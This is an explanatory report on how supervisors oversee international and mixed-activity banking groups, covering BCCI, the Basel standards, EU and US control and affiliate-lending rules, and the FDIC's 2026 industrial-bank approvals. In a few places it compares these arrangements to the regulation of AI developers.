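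- It had to receive financial and prudential information about the group's worldwide business, satisfy itself that the information was reliable, through on-site examination or other means, and assess what it meant for the group's soundness.
- It had to be able to prevent corporate affiliations or structures that undermined consolidated information or otherwise hindered supervision.
- It had to be able to stop the group from opening banking offices in particular jurisdictions.

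With only the first of these, a supervisor might find a group impossible to understand but have no power to change it. The other two gave it a say in how the group was organised and where it operated. In BCCI's case, they would have allowed a home authority to insist on a simpler structure or to keep the group out of countries where secrecy laws would hide its records. The standard also required practical capability, so hosts were to consider how the home authority worked and what their own dealings with it had been like, as well as its legal powers.

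Under the second standard, a bank needed permission from both the home and the host authority before it opened an office abroad. The host was to consider an application only after the home authority had agreed, and the home authority's consent was to take effect only if the host agreed too. Some groups had more than one home authority. If a bank chartered in country A belonged to a group supervised from country B and wanted to open an office in country C, C's supervisor would check that A's had consented, and A's would check with B's.

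The Committee also addressed banks managed far from their legal home. If either authority thought the Concordat's usual division of work did not suit the case, it had to open talks about who should take the lead. If it stayed silent, the others could assume it accepted the usual division. The rule targeted the kind of evasion that had helped BCCI. An authority in the Bank of England's position, which knew that a group's real head office was in London, would have had to raise the matter or accept its share of the work under the Concordat. But the rule required only talks, which the Bank of England and Luxembourg had already held about BCCI for years.

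**Access to information.** The third standard gave home authorities a right to gather information from their banks' offices abroad, by inspecting them or by other means the home authorities found satisfactory. Home and host authorities were to reach an understanding about this before either approved a new office, so they would negotiate access while the bank still needed approval from both.

The fourth standard allowed a host to restrict the foreign bank or keep it out if the host was not satisfied on any one of these points.

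### Why a host's refusal could replace a treaty

The host was to ask, in order, whether it had an understanding with the bank's home country about gathering information, whether the home authorities had consented to the expansion, and whether the home authority could carry out consolidated supervision. If any answer was no, and the home authority was unwilling or unable to fix the problem, the host was supposed to keep the bank from opening.

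The host authority could still choose to admit the bank under restrictions, but it then had to accept responsibility for supervising the bank's local offices itself, on what the Basle Committee called a "stand-alone" consolidated basis. This made leniency much less appealing, because a host could no longer admit a badly supervised bank and later say that supervising it was somebody else's job, as the Bank of England had done with BCCI.

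The standards needed no treaty or international enforcement body because each country already decided which foreign banks could open in its territory. The standards gave all of them the same grounds for refusing. A small country could ignore the Committee's advice, but if its banks wanted offices in London, New York or Tokyo, they had a strong reason to press their government for better supervision. In *Basle Committee on Banking Supervision Issues New Standards for International Bank Operations*, Zagaris (1992) expected the main pressure to fall on small jurisdictions that did not meet the standards. A country with a large market for AI services could try a similar approach with foreign developers.

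The pressure did not affect a bank that had no plans to expand, and it was weak against one that already had the offices it wanted. The first standard applied to the "creation and maintenance" of foreign offices, but the fourth dealt mainly with new offices and did not expressly require hosts to close existing ones. Countries that fell short also got time, because hosts were to give credit to authorities actively working to meet the standards. The arrangement also depended on hosts being willing to turn business away, and a financial centre that relied on income from foreign banks had a reason to be lenient.

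### How the rule entered law

The rule entered European law first, through the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 83/350/EEC* (1983), which followed the revised Concordat by a month and gave member states until July 1985 to comply. If a bank owned more than half of another bank or financial company, the parent bank's home authority had to supervise the two on a consolidated basis at least once a year. Authorities had more discretion over stakes between 25 and 50 per cent. Member states also had to remove legal obstacles that stopped a subsidiary from sending its parent the information needed for consolidation.

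But the directive covered only groups in which a bank owned another bank or a financial company. It would have required Luxembourg to consolidate the companies that BCCI SA owned, but not the holding company above it or its sister bank in the Cayman Islands. Member states could also leave out a company in a non-member country if that country's laws blocked the transfer of information. This exception was practical because supervisors cannot consolidate figures they cannot obtain, but it exempted companies in the places where supervisors most needed to look.

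Three European countries had already made extensive use of consolidated supervision by the time of the Commission's proposal, and in 1992 the Council recorded that the principle applied throughout the Community. Laifer therefore overstated the delay in implementing the 1983 Concordat by writing that same year that the countries that had agreed to follow it had only very recently begun to do so. The law also left out one type of group, which was a more serious problem than the delay.

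The US Congress acted before the Committee did. The Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, which became law in December 1991, required foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening a branch or agency in any state. The Federal Reserve could approve an application only if it found that authorities in the bank's home country supervised the bank comprehensively on a consolidated basis. It could also order an existing state-licensed branch to close if the bank did not meet that test. American law was stricter than the Committee's later standards because the Federal Reserve could not admit a bank that failed the test and supervise it on a stand-alone basis. In 1996 Congress relaxed the rule to allow approval where the home authorities were still working to establish consolidated supervision.

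In April 1992, three months before the Committee published its standards, the European Community closed the gap in its own law. *Council Directive 92/30/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1992) replaced the 1983 directive and extended consolidated supervision to banks owned by financial holding companies. A company counted as a subsidiary if, in the supervisors' opinion, a parent effectively exercised a dominant influence over it, so a group could not avoid consolidated supervision by keeping its shareholding low. Supervisors could also demand information from banks' commercial parent companies.

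The directive set out how to choose a lead supervisor, so a group could no longer go without one if no authority wanted the role. If a holding company owned banks in several member states, the lead was the authority that had licensed the bank in the holding company's own country. If there was no such bank, the authorities had to try to agree on a lead. If they failed, the role went to the authority that had licensed the bank with the largest balance sheet or, if balance sheets were equal, to the one that had granted its licence first.

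However, this procedure would have assigned BCCI to Luxembourg, where the group was registered but not run. The next directive, 95/26/EC of June 1995, which lawyers often call the post-BCCI directive, addressed that problem. It required a bank to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office, so that its supervisor would be close to the people who ran it. Authorities also had to refuse a licence if a bank's close links with other companies or people prevented effective supervision, or if the laws of a non-member country governing those companies or people did. The 1992 directive had mentioned refusal only in its preamble, as something member states could do. The 1995 directive also required auditors to report serious problems to supervisors, which Price Waterhouse had not clearly been obliged to do.

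### What still stood in the way in 1996

Problems with the minimum standards appeared quickly. At the end of 1994 the Committee and the Offshore Group of Banking Supervisors, whose members included the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and Singapore, formed a working group to study the problems. The Basle Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) set out the group's 29 recommendations, and supervisors from 140 countries endorsed the report's principles at a conference in Stockholm.

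Secrecy was the oldest obstacle. Home supervisors mostly needed information about loans and other assets, but they sometimes needed depositors' names, for example to find out whether a bank depended on a few large depositors or to follow up suspicions of serious crime. A few countries would not release these names under any promise of confidentiality, and others did not let foreign supervisors inspect banks at all. As a compromise, the working group proposed that the host could accompany the inspectors, examine the sensitive records itself, or let an approved auditor do the work on the home supervisor's instructions. Even so, some members insisted that a home supervisor that discovered a crime should get the host's approval before telling its own country's police.

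Hosts also had no common test of good home supervision, although the refusal mechanism depended on one. The Committee had surveyed national practices in 1993–94, but the answers were subjective and nobody had independently verified them. The working group therefore wrote a checklist. Among other things, a host should ask whether the home supervisor could see a bank's transactions with sister companies, whether it could prohibit structures designed to impede supervision, and whether it had a record of effective action when problems arose.

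The Basle Committee did not want to apply the checklist itself, because it feared that people would take any assessment as its seal of approval. There was no enthusiasm for giving the task to rating agencies or accounting firms either, so each host supervisor had to decide for itself. The Committee accepted that two hosts could reach opposite conclusions about the same home supervisor, because a host with few resources would need more from the home authority. The offshore supervisors went further than the larger countries in one respect. They had begun to make membership of their group partly conditional on a visit by an independent observer, and they planned to test existing members as well.

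The working group also found that some banks still escaped consolidated supervision. Shell branches held a licence in one country, but staff in another ran them. If the bank's home was in a third country, all three authorities might assume that one of the others was supervising the branch. Parallel-owned banks had the same owners but were not each other's subsidiaries, so no parent bank's accounts covered them both. BCCI's two main banks also fit this description, except that they shared a holding company. Five years after BCCI closed, the working group was still asking supervisors to bring parallel-owned banks under consolidated supervision, if necessary by forcing them to restructure.

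### Did the 1992 standards change much?

Alford (1992) argued in *Basle Committee minimum standards* that the new rules did not significantly improve international banking regulation, that countries would struggle to implement them, and that banks could use the remaining gaps to avoid regulation. The 1996 report supports him on implementation and on the gaps.

His broader judgement is harder to assess. He was right that the standards contained few new ideas. The Committee had recommended consolidation in 1979, and in 1983 it had told hosts to discourage or forbid badly supervised banks. The standards did not lead to the American law of 1991 or the European directive of April 1992, since both came first. The 140 endorsements in Stockholm do not prove much either, because supervisors from dozens of countries had endorsed the 1983 Concordat without any effect on BCCI.

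But Alford may have underestimated the effect of turning optional advice into a standard. Before 1992, a host country that refused a bank because of poor home supervision was only following advice, and the home country could take the refusal as an insult or as protectionism. Afterwards, the host could point to a standard that the main financial centres expected each other to apply. The Committee built on this in 1997 with its Core Principles, 25 requirements for bank supervision in general, which it drew up with supervisors from outside the G10. Alford's later article, *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision*, describes how a series of bank failures and financial crises gradually turned voluntary cooperation among supervisors into binding law in the European Union.

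Two of the Committee's current principles cite papers older than the 1992 minimum standards but not the standards themselves. The principle on consolidated supervision, which appears in Better Regulation's *Principle 12* (2024), cites the papers of 1979, 1983 and 1996. The principle on relations between home and host authorities, in Better Regulation's *Principle 13* (2024), cites those of 1983, 1990 and 1996, along with a 2003 paper on shell banks. The 1996 report, which both principles cite, restates all four of the 1992 standards.

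## What can a supervisor of a banking group require today?

The supervisor of a banking group can demand information from companies it does not license, veto acquisitions, reject unsuitable owners and limit how much money the bank passes to its affiliates. These powers come from national law. The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) describes the powers that countries should give their supervisors. The Committee calls the principles the de facto minimum standards for supervising banks, and supervisors endorsed the current version in April 2024. A country that ignores the principles does not breach a treaty, but it can expect a poor assessment from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which use them to assess national systems.

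### What Principle 12 requires

Principle 12 covers consolidated supervision. In *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), the Basel Committee lists seven essential criteria for judging whether a country complies. The supervisor of a banking group must:

- understand the group's structure and all its material activities, including those outside banking;
- apply prudential rules to the group, and collect its figures, on a consolidated basis;
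- check that head office oversees foreign operations properly and can get all material information from them;
- visit the foreign offices periodically and meet the host supervisors;
- review the main activities of parent companies and their affiliates that could materially affect the bank;
- limit what the group does and where it does it, if necessary by closing foreign offices;
- supervise each bank in the group on a solo basis as well.

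The strongest of these requirements, including capital and lending limits, cover only the banking group, which includes the bank's holding company. For an industrial company outside the group but under the same owner, the supervisor needs enough information to judge whether the company endangers the bank, and the power to act if it does. The Basel Committee (2024) defines "bank" as "bank and banking group" unless a principle refers to the bank alone, so the other principles also apply to the group. For example, a requirement for sound risk management covers the group even where the text does not mention one.

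Under Principle 12, a supervisor can limit a group's activities or locations on three grounds. The activities may expose the bank to too much risk, another domestic authority may supervise them too weakly, or they may hinder consolidated supervision. A supervisor could have used the third ground against BCCI without proving fraud or waiting for a loss. It also covers offices that are already open, whereas the 1992 minimum standards dealt mainly with new ones.

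### Who belongs to the group

A supervisor needs a control test to decide which companies it is supervising as a group. In the United States, the test comes from the *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956*, which the Federal Reserve administers. A company controls a bank if it meets any of three conditions:

- it owns or can vote at least 25 per cent of any class of the bank's voting shares;
- it controls the election of a majority of the bank's directors;
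- the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors determines, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that it exercises a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

A company that meets the test is a bank holding company and must register with the Federal Reserve. The same test determines which other companies are its subsidiaries.

The 25 per cent rule applies mechanically to each class of voting shares. Suppose a bank has 90 million ordinary voting shares and 10 million voting shares of a second class. A company that buys 2.5 million of the second class controls the bank under the rule, although it owns only 2.5 per cent of all the voting shares and may never have tried to influence anyone. The rule is crude, but it means the supervisor does not have to argue about who really runs the bank.

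"Controlling influence" covers companies whose shareholding is below 25 per cent. The Federal Reserve presumes that a company with less than 5 per cent of every class of voting shares has no control. Above that level, it looks at other ties between the investor and the bank. Its 2020 rule, *Control and Divestiture Proceedings*, expanded the list of ties that create a presumption of control, so that investors could tell in advance whether they would be presumed to have control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) arranges many of these ties in tiers, with stricter limits as the shareholding grows.

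| Investor's share of any class of votes | Examples of ties that create a presumption of control |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | Its representatives fill a quarter of the board; it supplies the chief executive; its business with the bank makes up 10% of the bank's annual revenue or expenses |
| 10% or more | Its business with the bank is not on market terms, or makes up 5% of revenue or expenses |
| 15% or more | It supplies the chair of the board or one senior manager; its business with the bank makes up 2% of revenue or expenses |

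A technology company might own 8 per cent of a bank's voting shares and sell it computing services that make up 6 per cent of the bank's expenses. If they have no other significant ties, the Federal Reserve presumes that the company does not control the bank. If the company raises its stake to 10 per cent and the services stay the same, the Federal Reserve presumes that it does, though the company can try to rebut this with evidence. A control test for AI groups would have to deal with similar investors, such as a cloud provider with a minority stake in a developer that depends on the provider's computers.

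An investor is presumed to control a company, whatever its share of the votes, if it has certain other ties to it, for example if it owns a third of the company's total equity, runs it under a management contract or consolidates it in its own accounts. An investor that cuts its holding from 30 to 20 per cent is normally still presumed to control the company for two years.

The Capital Requirements Regulation, the European Union's main rulebook on bank capital, takes its definition of control largely from accounting law. A parent controls a subsidiary if it holds a majority of the votes, if it is a shareholder with the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or if a contract or the subsidiary's articles give it a dominant influence. The definition also covers similar relationships, so a parent can have control without a majority, as it could under the 1992 directive. A shareholder with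 30 per cent of the votes automatically controls a bank in the United States, while in Europe control would usually depend on the shareholder's other powers over the bank.

Both systems can miss a hidden owner. The American Act also applies only to companies and certain trusts, so an individual who owns a bank directly does not become a bank holding company, no matter how many other businesses they own.

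### Capital for the whole group

Once the supervisor has defined the group's boundary, it can set a capital requirement for everything inside. The Bank Holding Company Act authorises the Federal Reserve to do this for holding companies, and requires it to try to make the requirements countercyclical. This means that companies build up capital when the economy grows and can draw on it when the economy shrinks.

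In the earlier example of double gearing, a consolidated rule would reveal the group's shortfall of 40. To fix it, the group would have to raise money from outside, keep more of its profits or reduce its risks, since having the subsidiary sell more shares to the parent would not help. Under Principle 11, on corrective powers, a supervisor should be able to make the group act by restricting dividends and share repurchases or withholding approval for new acquisitions.

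Under American law, the Federal Reserve cannot set capital rules for an insurer or a securities broker in the group if that company already meets its own regulator's requirements. It can still take that company's risks into account when it sets the holding company's capital requirement.

The details change often. In March 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed that the largest banks calculate their risk-based capital requirements with one method instead of two, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026). At the same time, the Federal Reserve proposed a new way to measure the danger that the largest groups pose to the financial system. This measure determines how much extra capital they must hold.

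### Reports and examinations

The accuracy of a consolidated capital figure depends on the information behind it. The Basel Committee wants supervisors to be able to request information from any company in the wider group, whatever its business, if the information is material to the bank's condition or risks or is needed to plan for the bank's failure. It also wants all the companies under consolidated supervision to report for the same dates. Otherwise, a group could move a bad loan to whichever company was not about to report.

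The Bank Holding Company Act lets the Federal Reserve require reports under oath from a holding company and any of its subsidiaries. These can cover the company's finances, its systems for controlling risk and its transactions with the group's banks. The Federal Reserve can also send examiners. If the group owns a leasing company that no regulator licenses, for example, examiners can check whether losses on its loans could endanger the bank. In an investigation, the Federal Reserve can issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents.

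The subpoena power extends only to places under American jurisdiction, so it would not have helped much with BCCI's records in London or Abu Dhabi. But the Act also requires the Federal Reserve to reject a company's application to acquire a bank unless the company gives adequate assurances that it will supply whatever information the Federal Reserve needs about its operations and those of any affiliate. A group that wants to grow therefore has a reason to find a way around the secrecy laws of the places where it does business.

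### Approving purchases, owners and managers

A company needs the Federal Reserve's permission to become a bank holding company. An existing holding company generally needs permission to acquire more than 5 per cent of another bank's voting shares. The Federal Reserve must consider the finances and management of the companies involved, their record in fighting money laundering, the effect on competition and the risk to the stability of the financial system. If it does not act within 91 days of receiving the complete record, the law treats the application as approved.

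In the EU, anyone who wants to acquire at least 10 per cent of a bank's capital or votes, or a smaller stake that brings significant influence, must first notify the supervisors, who can object. The buyer must notify them again before reaching 20, 30 or 50 per cent. These rules partly make up for the EU's narrower definition of control, since supervisors can examine a large shareholder even if its other companies never become part of the banking group.

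While these rules deal with companies that buy banks, Principle 7 covers what the group itself buys. A bank should need its supervisor's approval before making a major acquisition, and the supervisor should review major acquisitions by other companies in the banking group. The supervisor should also be able to forbid a purchase in a country whose laws would block information the supervisor needs. It could therefore stop a bank from buying a lender in a strict secrecy jurisdiction, even if the lender were cheap and profitable.

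When a bank applies for a licence, Principle 5 requires the authority to identify its major shareholders, including the people who ultimately benefit from the shares, and to assess their suitability. Directors and senior managers must pass a "fit and proper" test of their skills, experience and integrity. A criminal record or an adverse ruling by another regulator can disqualify them. The Bank Holding Company Act likewise requires the Federal Reserve to weigh the competence, experience and integrity of a company's officers, directors and principal shareholders.

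The Basel rule is weaker for the people who run a parent company. Principle 12 includes a power to set and enforce fitness standards for them, but the Basel Committee lists it as an "additional" criterion, not one of the seven essential ones. This gap is odd because a parent's chief executive may have more influence over the bank than anyone on the bank's own board.

A supervisor can vet a bank's owners only if it knows who they are, and BCCI used nominees to hide its ownership of First American. To address this problem, Principle 6 requires supervisors to obtain the identities of people who hold bank shares through nominees. It also allows them to reverse a change in ownership that they approved on the basis of false information. That power would have been useful once the Federal Reserve learned of BCCI's ownership, but it would not have helped the Federal Reserve discover it any sooner.

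### Forcing a group to change its structure

A supervisor has the most influence over a group's structure before it grants a licence. Under Principle 5, licensing authorities should make sure that the structure of the bank and its wider group will not hinder solo or consolidated supervision, or make problems harder to correct later. Under Principle 8, supervisors assess whether they could close or sell a failing bank in an orderly way. If the group's structure would hinder this, they should require changes, which may include reorganising who owns what.

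Section 5(e) of the US Bank Holding Company Act gives the Federal Reserve a strong but narrow power over existing groups. It can act if it has reasonable cause to believe that a holding company's non-bank business poses a serious risk to the safety, soundness or stability of one of its banks, and that keeping the business is inconsistent with sound banking principles or the purposes of the banking laws. For example, a holding company might own a bank and a commodity trader whose losses threaten the bank. After giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Federal Reserve can order the holding company to close the trading business, or to sell it or distribute its shares to the holding company's own shareholders, normally within 120 days.

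The company can choose to give up the bank instead. Either choice separates the bank from the risky business, which is the purpose of the law. But a company that gives up its bank can continue the risky business, and if it has no other bank, the Federal Reserve no longer supervises it.

Section 5(e) does not allow the Federal Reserve to break up a group merely because nobody can understand its structure. Under the Basel standard, which goes further, a supervisor should limit a group's activities whenever they hinder consolidated supervision. An American supervisor that finds a group's structure too opaque may have more success refusing the group's next application.

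A less drastic option is to ring-fence the bank, which means isolating it from decisions elsewhere in the group that could harm it. Principle 11 lists this among the corrective powers a supervisor should have. For example, a supervisor might order a bank to stop lending to a parent that is running out of cash. It can do this quickly and without deciding who should own the bank.

### Limits on deals between a bank and its affiliates

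American law restricts such lending at all times, not only in a crisis. Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act limit what a bank can do for its affiliates. According to a Federal Reserve memo on their coverage (2021), section 23A is meant to prevent affiliates from misusing the bank's resources and to limit the bank's ability to pass on its federal subsidy. The subsidy exists because deposit insurance and access to central bank loans let a bank borrow more cheaply than other companies can.

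*Section 23A. Relations with affiliates* limits a bank's "covered transactions" with its affiliates. These include loans to an affiliate, guarantees of its debts, investments in its securities and most purchases of its assets. Covered transactions with any one affiliate cannot exceed 10 per cent of the bank's capital stock and surplus, a measure of its capital, and those with all affiliates together cannot exceed 20 per cent. The Federal Reserve's regulation still contained the 10 per cent limit in June 2026, according to *What is the maximum amount of covered transactions that a member bank* in the government's online edition.

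For a bank with $50 billion of capital and surplus, the limits are:

- one affiliate: 10% × $50 billion = $5 billion;
- all affiliates: 20% × $50 billion = $10 billion.

Suppose the bank has lent $3 billion to a leasing company under the same parent and guaranteed $1 billion of that company's bonds. The bank has also lent $4 billion to a securities broker in the group and $1 billion to the parent.

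| Affiliate | Covered transactions | Room under its own limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing company | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Securities broker | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Parent | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| All affiliates | $9 billion | $1 billion under the overall limit |

The parent asks to borrow another $3 billion from the bank. The limit on loans to the parent would allow this, but the bank has only $1 billion left under the overall limit. The bank must therefore refuse at least $2 billion of the request, even if the parent appoints the bank's directors.

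The limits also tighten when the bank loses money. If losses reduced its capital and surplus to $40 billion, the overall limit would fall to $8 billion, below the $9 billion already outstanding. The bank would not have to cancel its existing loans, but it could not add to them, because under Section 23A the total must be within the limit whenever the bank makes a new transaction.

Loans and guarantees within the limits need collateral too. For every $1 billion lent or guaranteed, the bank must hold collateral worth at least $1 billion for US government debt, $1.1 billion for state or local government debt, $1.2 billion for other debt and $1.3 billion for shares or property. The collateral must keep that value throughout, so an affiliate may have to supply more if markets fall. The bank cannot accept securities issued by its own affiliates, because they would probably lose value just when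 the bank needed them.

The statute blocks several ways around the limits. If the bank lends $500 million to an outside customer and the customer passes the money to the leasing company, the loan counts as one to the leasing company. The simplest way for a group to move losses into an insured bank is to sell it bad assets, so the statute also bars the bank from buying low-quality assets from an affiliate, such as loans more than 30 days overdue. There is a narrow exception for commitments the bank made earlier.

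Section 23A's definition of an affiliate also covers more than parents and subsidiaries. It includes companies controlled by the same shareholders as the bank, companies that share a majority of their directors with the bank, and investment funds that the bank advises. The Federal Reserve can add any company whose relationship with the bank might lead to transactions that harm the bank. These provisions cover some of the parallel-owned companies that consolidated accounts leave out.

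But the limits have significant exemptions. A loan fully secured by US government debt does not count towards them. Banks can lend freely to each other if the same company controls at least 80 per cent of both, although they still cannot buy each other's low-quality assets. Most of a bank's non-bank subsidiaries do not count as affiliates, because the law treats them as part of the bank. The limits therefore apply when value moves from the bank and these subsidiaries to the rest of the group.

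Section 23B requires a bank to deal with its affiliates on terms at least as favourable to the bank as it would get from an unrelated company, whatever the size of the deal. If no comparable deal exists, the bank must offer terms that it would in good faith offer to an outsider. The rule covers services as well as loans. A bank that paid a sister company $20 million a year for software that outsiders sold for $12 million would break the rule, even though the payment would be far below any limit in section 23A.

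Section 23B also forbids the bank and its affiliates to advertise or agree that the bank is responsible for an affiliate's debts (U.S. Code). Such claims would increase the pressure on a bank to rescue companies that share its name.

### The parent's duty to support its bank

Sections 23A and 23B restrict the support a bank gives to its group, while the "source of strength" doctrine requires the parent to support the bank. The Federal Reserve put the doctrine into a regulation in 1984, and Congress made it a statutory duty in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Regulators must now require a bank's holding company to be able to help the bank financially if the bank is in distress.

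The duty weakens the parent's limited liability. The Supreme Court said in *Bestfoods* that a legislature has to displace that protection directly. The Federal Reserve faced a similar problem before 1990, when it tried to make MCorp, a Texas holding company, put money into its failing banks. A federal appeals court held that the Federal Reserve had no authority to do so, and the Supreme Court ended the case the next year on other grounds, without settling the point. The 2010 law gave the duty a firmer legal basis by stating it expressly.

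A parent with an express duty to support its bank may not have the money to do so. In many groups, the parent's most valuable asset is the bank, so the parent is poorest when the bank most needs help. Supervisors therefore have to check the parent's cash, debts and other businesses while the bank is still healthy. The Basel standard requires less than American law. Its Principle 5 requires licensing authorities to assess whether shareholders could provide more money if necessary, but does not oblige the shareholders to provide it.

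The duty can also conflict with promises to the group's other customers. If the money would come from an insurer or a securities firm in the group, section 5(g) of the Bank Holding Company Act lets that firm's regulator block the transfer if it finds that the transfer would seriously damage the firm. An insurance regulator might do this to protect policyholders, who never agreed to insure a bank's depositors. The Federal Reserve can then order the group to give up the bank, normally within 180 days, and restrict the bank's dealings with its affiliates in the meantime. This resolves the legal conflict, but a failing bank may not last that long, and buyers may be scarce.

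### Groups that combine banking, insurance and securities

Conflicts between regulators are more likely in a financial conglomerate, a group with significant business in at least two of banking, insurance and securities. The Joint Forum's 2012 principles for these groups cover supervisors' powers, cooperation between supervisors, corporate governance, capital and liquidity, and risk management. They differ from ordinary bank supervision mainly in applying all of these to the whole conglomerate, including its unregulated companies, with one supervisor coordinating the work at group level.

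This is useful for detecting concentrated lending. Suppose a bank and an insurer in the same group each lend $3 billion to one property developer. Each loan may comply with the rules for the lender's industry, so neither regulator has a reason to object. Only someone who looks at both sets of accounts can see that the group could lose up to $6 billion if the developer fails.

Like the Core Principles, the Joint Forum's principles do not bind anyone until a country turns them into law or supervisory practice. They influence bank supervision mainly through the Basel Committee, which cites them as a reference for its principles on supervisory powers, reporting, consolidated supervision and risk management.

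### Two layers of supervision

None of these powers replaces solo supervision. The Basel Committee's *General approach* (2024) lists it first among the perspectives supervisors need on a bank that belongs to a group.

In the United States, different agencies often supervise the bank and the group. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises nationally chartered banks, while the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own them. After Congress in 1999 allowed banks to combine with insurers and securities firms, the Federal Reserve (2000) described its role as "umbrella supervisor", saying it would analyse the whole organisation but would not extend traditional bank supervision to every company within it.

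By 2008 the Federal Reserve was putting more weight on supervising banking groups as a whole. In *Consolidated Supervision of Bank Holding Companies and the Combined U.S. Operations of* (2008), a letter to its supervisors, it warned that the growth and complexity of these groups made it harder for any single supervisor to see all of a firm's risks. In its guidance for the largest groups, it still told staff to rely as far as possible on the work of the individual companies' supervisors, and to concentrate on the holding company and the non-bank subsidiaries that could harm it.

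The Federal Reserve has recently made that reliance stricter. Its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) reminds examiners that the 1999 law requires them to rely on other agencies' examinations of a group's banks "to the fullest extent possible". An earlier version allowed staff to do their own examinations only if such reliance was "impossible", according to American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*. Avoiding duplication has practical benefits, since the Federal Reserve supervises more than 3,300 holding companies (*Supervisory Developments*, 2026). The policy is also part of what a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026) called the biggest overhaul of American bank supervision since the 2008 crisis. Regulators say examiners had become preoccupied with minor matters, while critics say the changes together will weaken the financial system.

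Under Principle 12, supervisors should act when reputational risks from the wider group may endanger a bank, but the Federal Reserve announced in June 2025 that its examiners would no longer consider reputation risk. In February 2026 it proposed to make this a formal rule. The Fed says it wants to stop its staff from pressing banks to drop customers over their beliefs or lawful business. That aim has little to do with affiliates, and examiners can still object to an affiliate that could cause the bank financial losses. They may find it harder to object earlier, when the only sign of trouble is that the bank shares a name with a failing sister company.

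A supervisor that relies on another agency also needs that agency to share what it knows. In 1981, the Comptroller's office failed to pass on its reports about BCCI's nominees.

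## What happens when a bank belongs to a commercial or technology group?

Supervisors have the most power over a group when nearly all of it is in finance. A mixed-activity group combines a regulated financial firm with commercial businesses, and the bank may be a small part of a company that mainly makes cars or sells goods online. Such a group is the closest banking precedent for a conglomerate that owns an AI developer, because most of the conglomerate is also in other businesses. Legislators have tried three solutions: forbidding the combination, supervising only the bank and its dealings with the group, and placing the financial companies under a separate, supervised holding company.

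### The American separation of banking and commerce

In the United States, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated banking from securities business, and the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 stopped banks from joining groups that contained insurers or non-financial firms. In 1999 Congress let well-capitalised and well-managed banking groups move into insurance and securities but kept tight limits on commerce, as Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues recount in *Big tech regulation* (2022), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). A bank holding company may still own up to 5 per cent of a commercial company's voting shares if this does not give it control.

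Conflicts of interest are one reason for the ban. An online shop earns money on every sale, so its managers want customers to get credit, while a bank should lend only to people who are likely to repay. If one group owns both, the shop's managers may press the bank to approve weak borrowers, and insured deposits would fund the loans. The ban prevents this without requiring any supervisor to understand retailing. But it also rules out combinations that might help customers, such as a lender that uses a shop's sales records to assess small traders whom other banks would turn away.

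### The industrial loan company exemption

The ban has a well-known gap for industrial loan companies, also called industrial banks, which are state-chartered lenders that can take certain kinds of deposits. Goodwin's *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains when a company can own one without becoming a bank holding company. On 5 March 1987, the lender's home state must have had, or been considering, a law requiring such lenders to carry federal deposit insurance. The lender must also either have no more than $100 million of assets or refuse demand deposits, the kind held in ordinary checking accounts. A lender that refuses demand deposits can still offer other accounts that let customers write cheques, so customers may notice little difference from a bank.

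Under the exemption, the Federal Reserve does not supervise the parent, which can carry on any business unless state law restricts it. California, for example, limits the parents of its industrial loan companies to financial activities.

For decades, mostly carmakers and other industrial firms used the exemption, to finance their own customers. In 2005, Walmart applied to use it. Its competitors and the banking industry objected that the retailer would gain an unfair advantage by owning an insured lender without the usual oversight. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits and so can block a new charter, delayed its decisions and then imposed a moratorium on new industrial loan companies with non-financial parents. It approved no new ones between 2008 and 2020.

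Without a consolidated supervisor, the FDIC gets much of its access to the parent by contract. Its 2021 rule, *Parent Companies of Industrial Banks and Industrial Loan Companies*, makes a written agreement a condition of approval. The parent must list its subsidiaries every year, report on their operations and let the FDIC examine all of them. It must also maintain the lender's capital and liquidity, and must hold fewer than half the seats on the lender's board. The lender needs the FDIC's approval before it contracts with the parent for important services or hires a senior executive who has worked for an affiliate in the past three years.

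The FDIC considered tightening this rule in 2024, citing the risks of operating without federal consolidated supervision. It withdrew the proposal in July 2025 and asked for public comment on how it should judge applications, then began approving applications from carmakers six months later.

### Ford's bank

On 22 January 2026 the FDIC approved deposit insurance for banks owned by Ford and General Motors. By June it had also approved applications from Edward Jones, an investment firm, and Stellantis, another carmaker.

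The FDIC's order on Ford, *Application for Federal Deposit Insurance*, shows how a regulator can supervise a bank and its dealings with a commercial group. Ford Credit Bank must start with $1.5 billion of capital and always hold core capital of at least 15 per cent of its assets, so its initial capital would support at most $10 billion of assets ($1.5 billion ÷ 0.15). It must keep its accounts and customer data separate from Ford's, write its own operating policies and have a board with a majority of directors who are independent of Ford. It also needs the FDIC's consent for its staff bonus plan and must set the performance targets independently of Ford.

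None of this regulates how Ford makes cars. The FDIC set no capital requirement for Ford and, unlike in its 2008 approvals, did not limit the parent's activities. But the bank's performance will still depend heavily on Ford's, because its main business will be buying the loan and lease contracts that customers sign at Ford dealerships. Section 23A's rule on money that reaches an affiliate through an outside customer might have restricted this business. But the FDIC explained that regulators have not applied the rule to contracts bought from independent dealers, as long as the bank and its affiliates do not finance the dealers' unsold cars.

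Ford's bank can therefore put most of its money into helping Ford sell cars without reaching the limits on affiliate deals. If buyers lost confidence in Ford, the resale value of its cars would probably fall, which would reduce the value of the bank's collateral. The 15 per cent capital requirement gives some protection against this, but separate records and an independent board do not.

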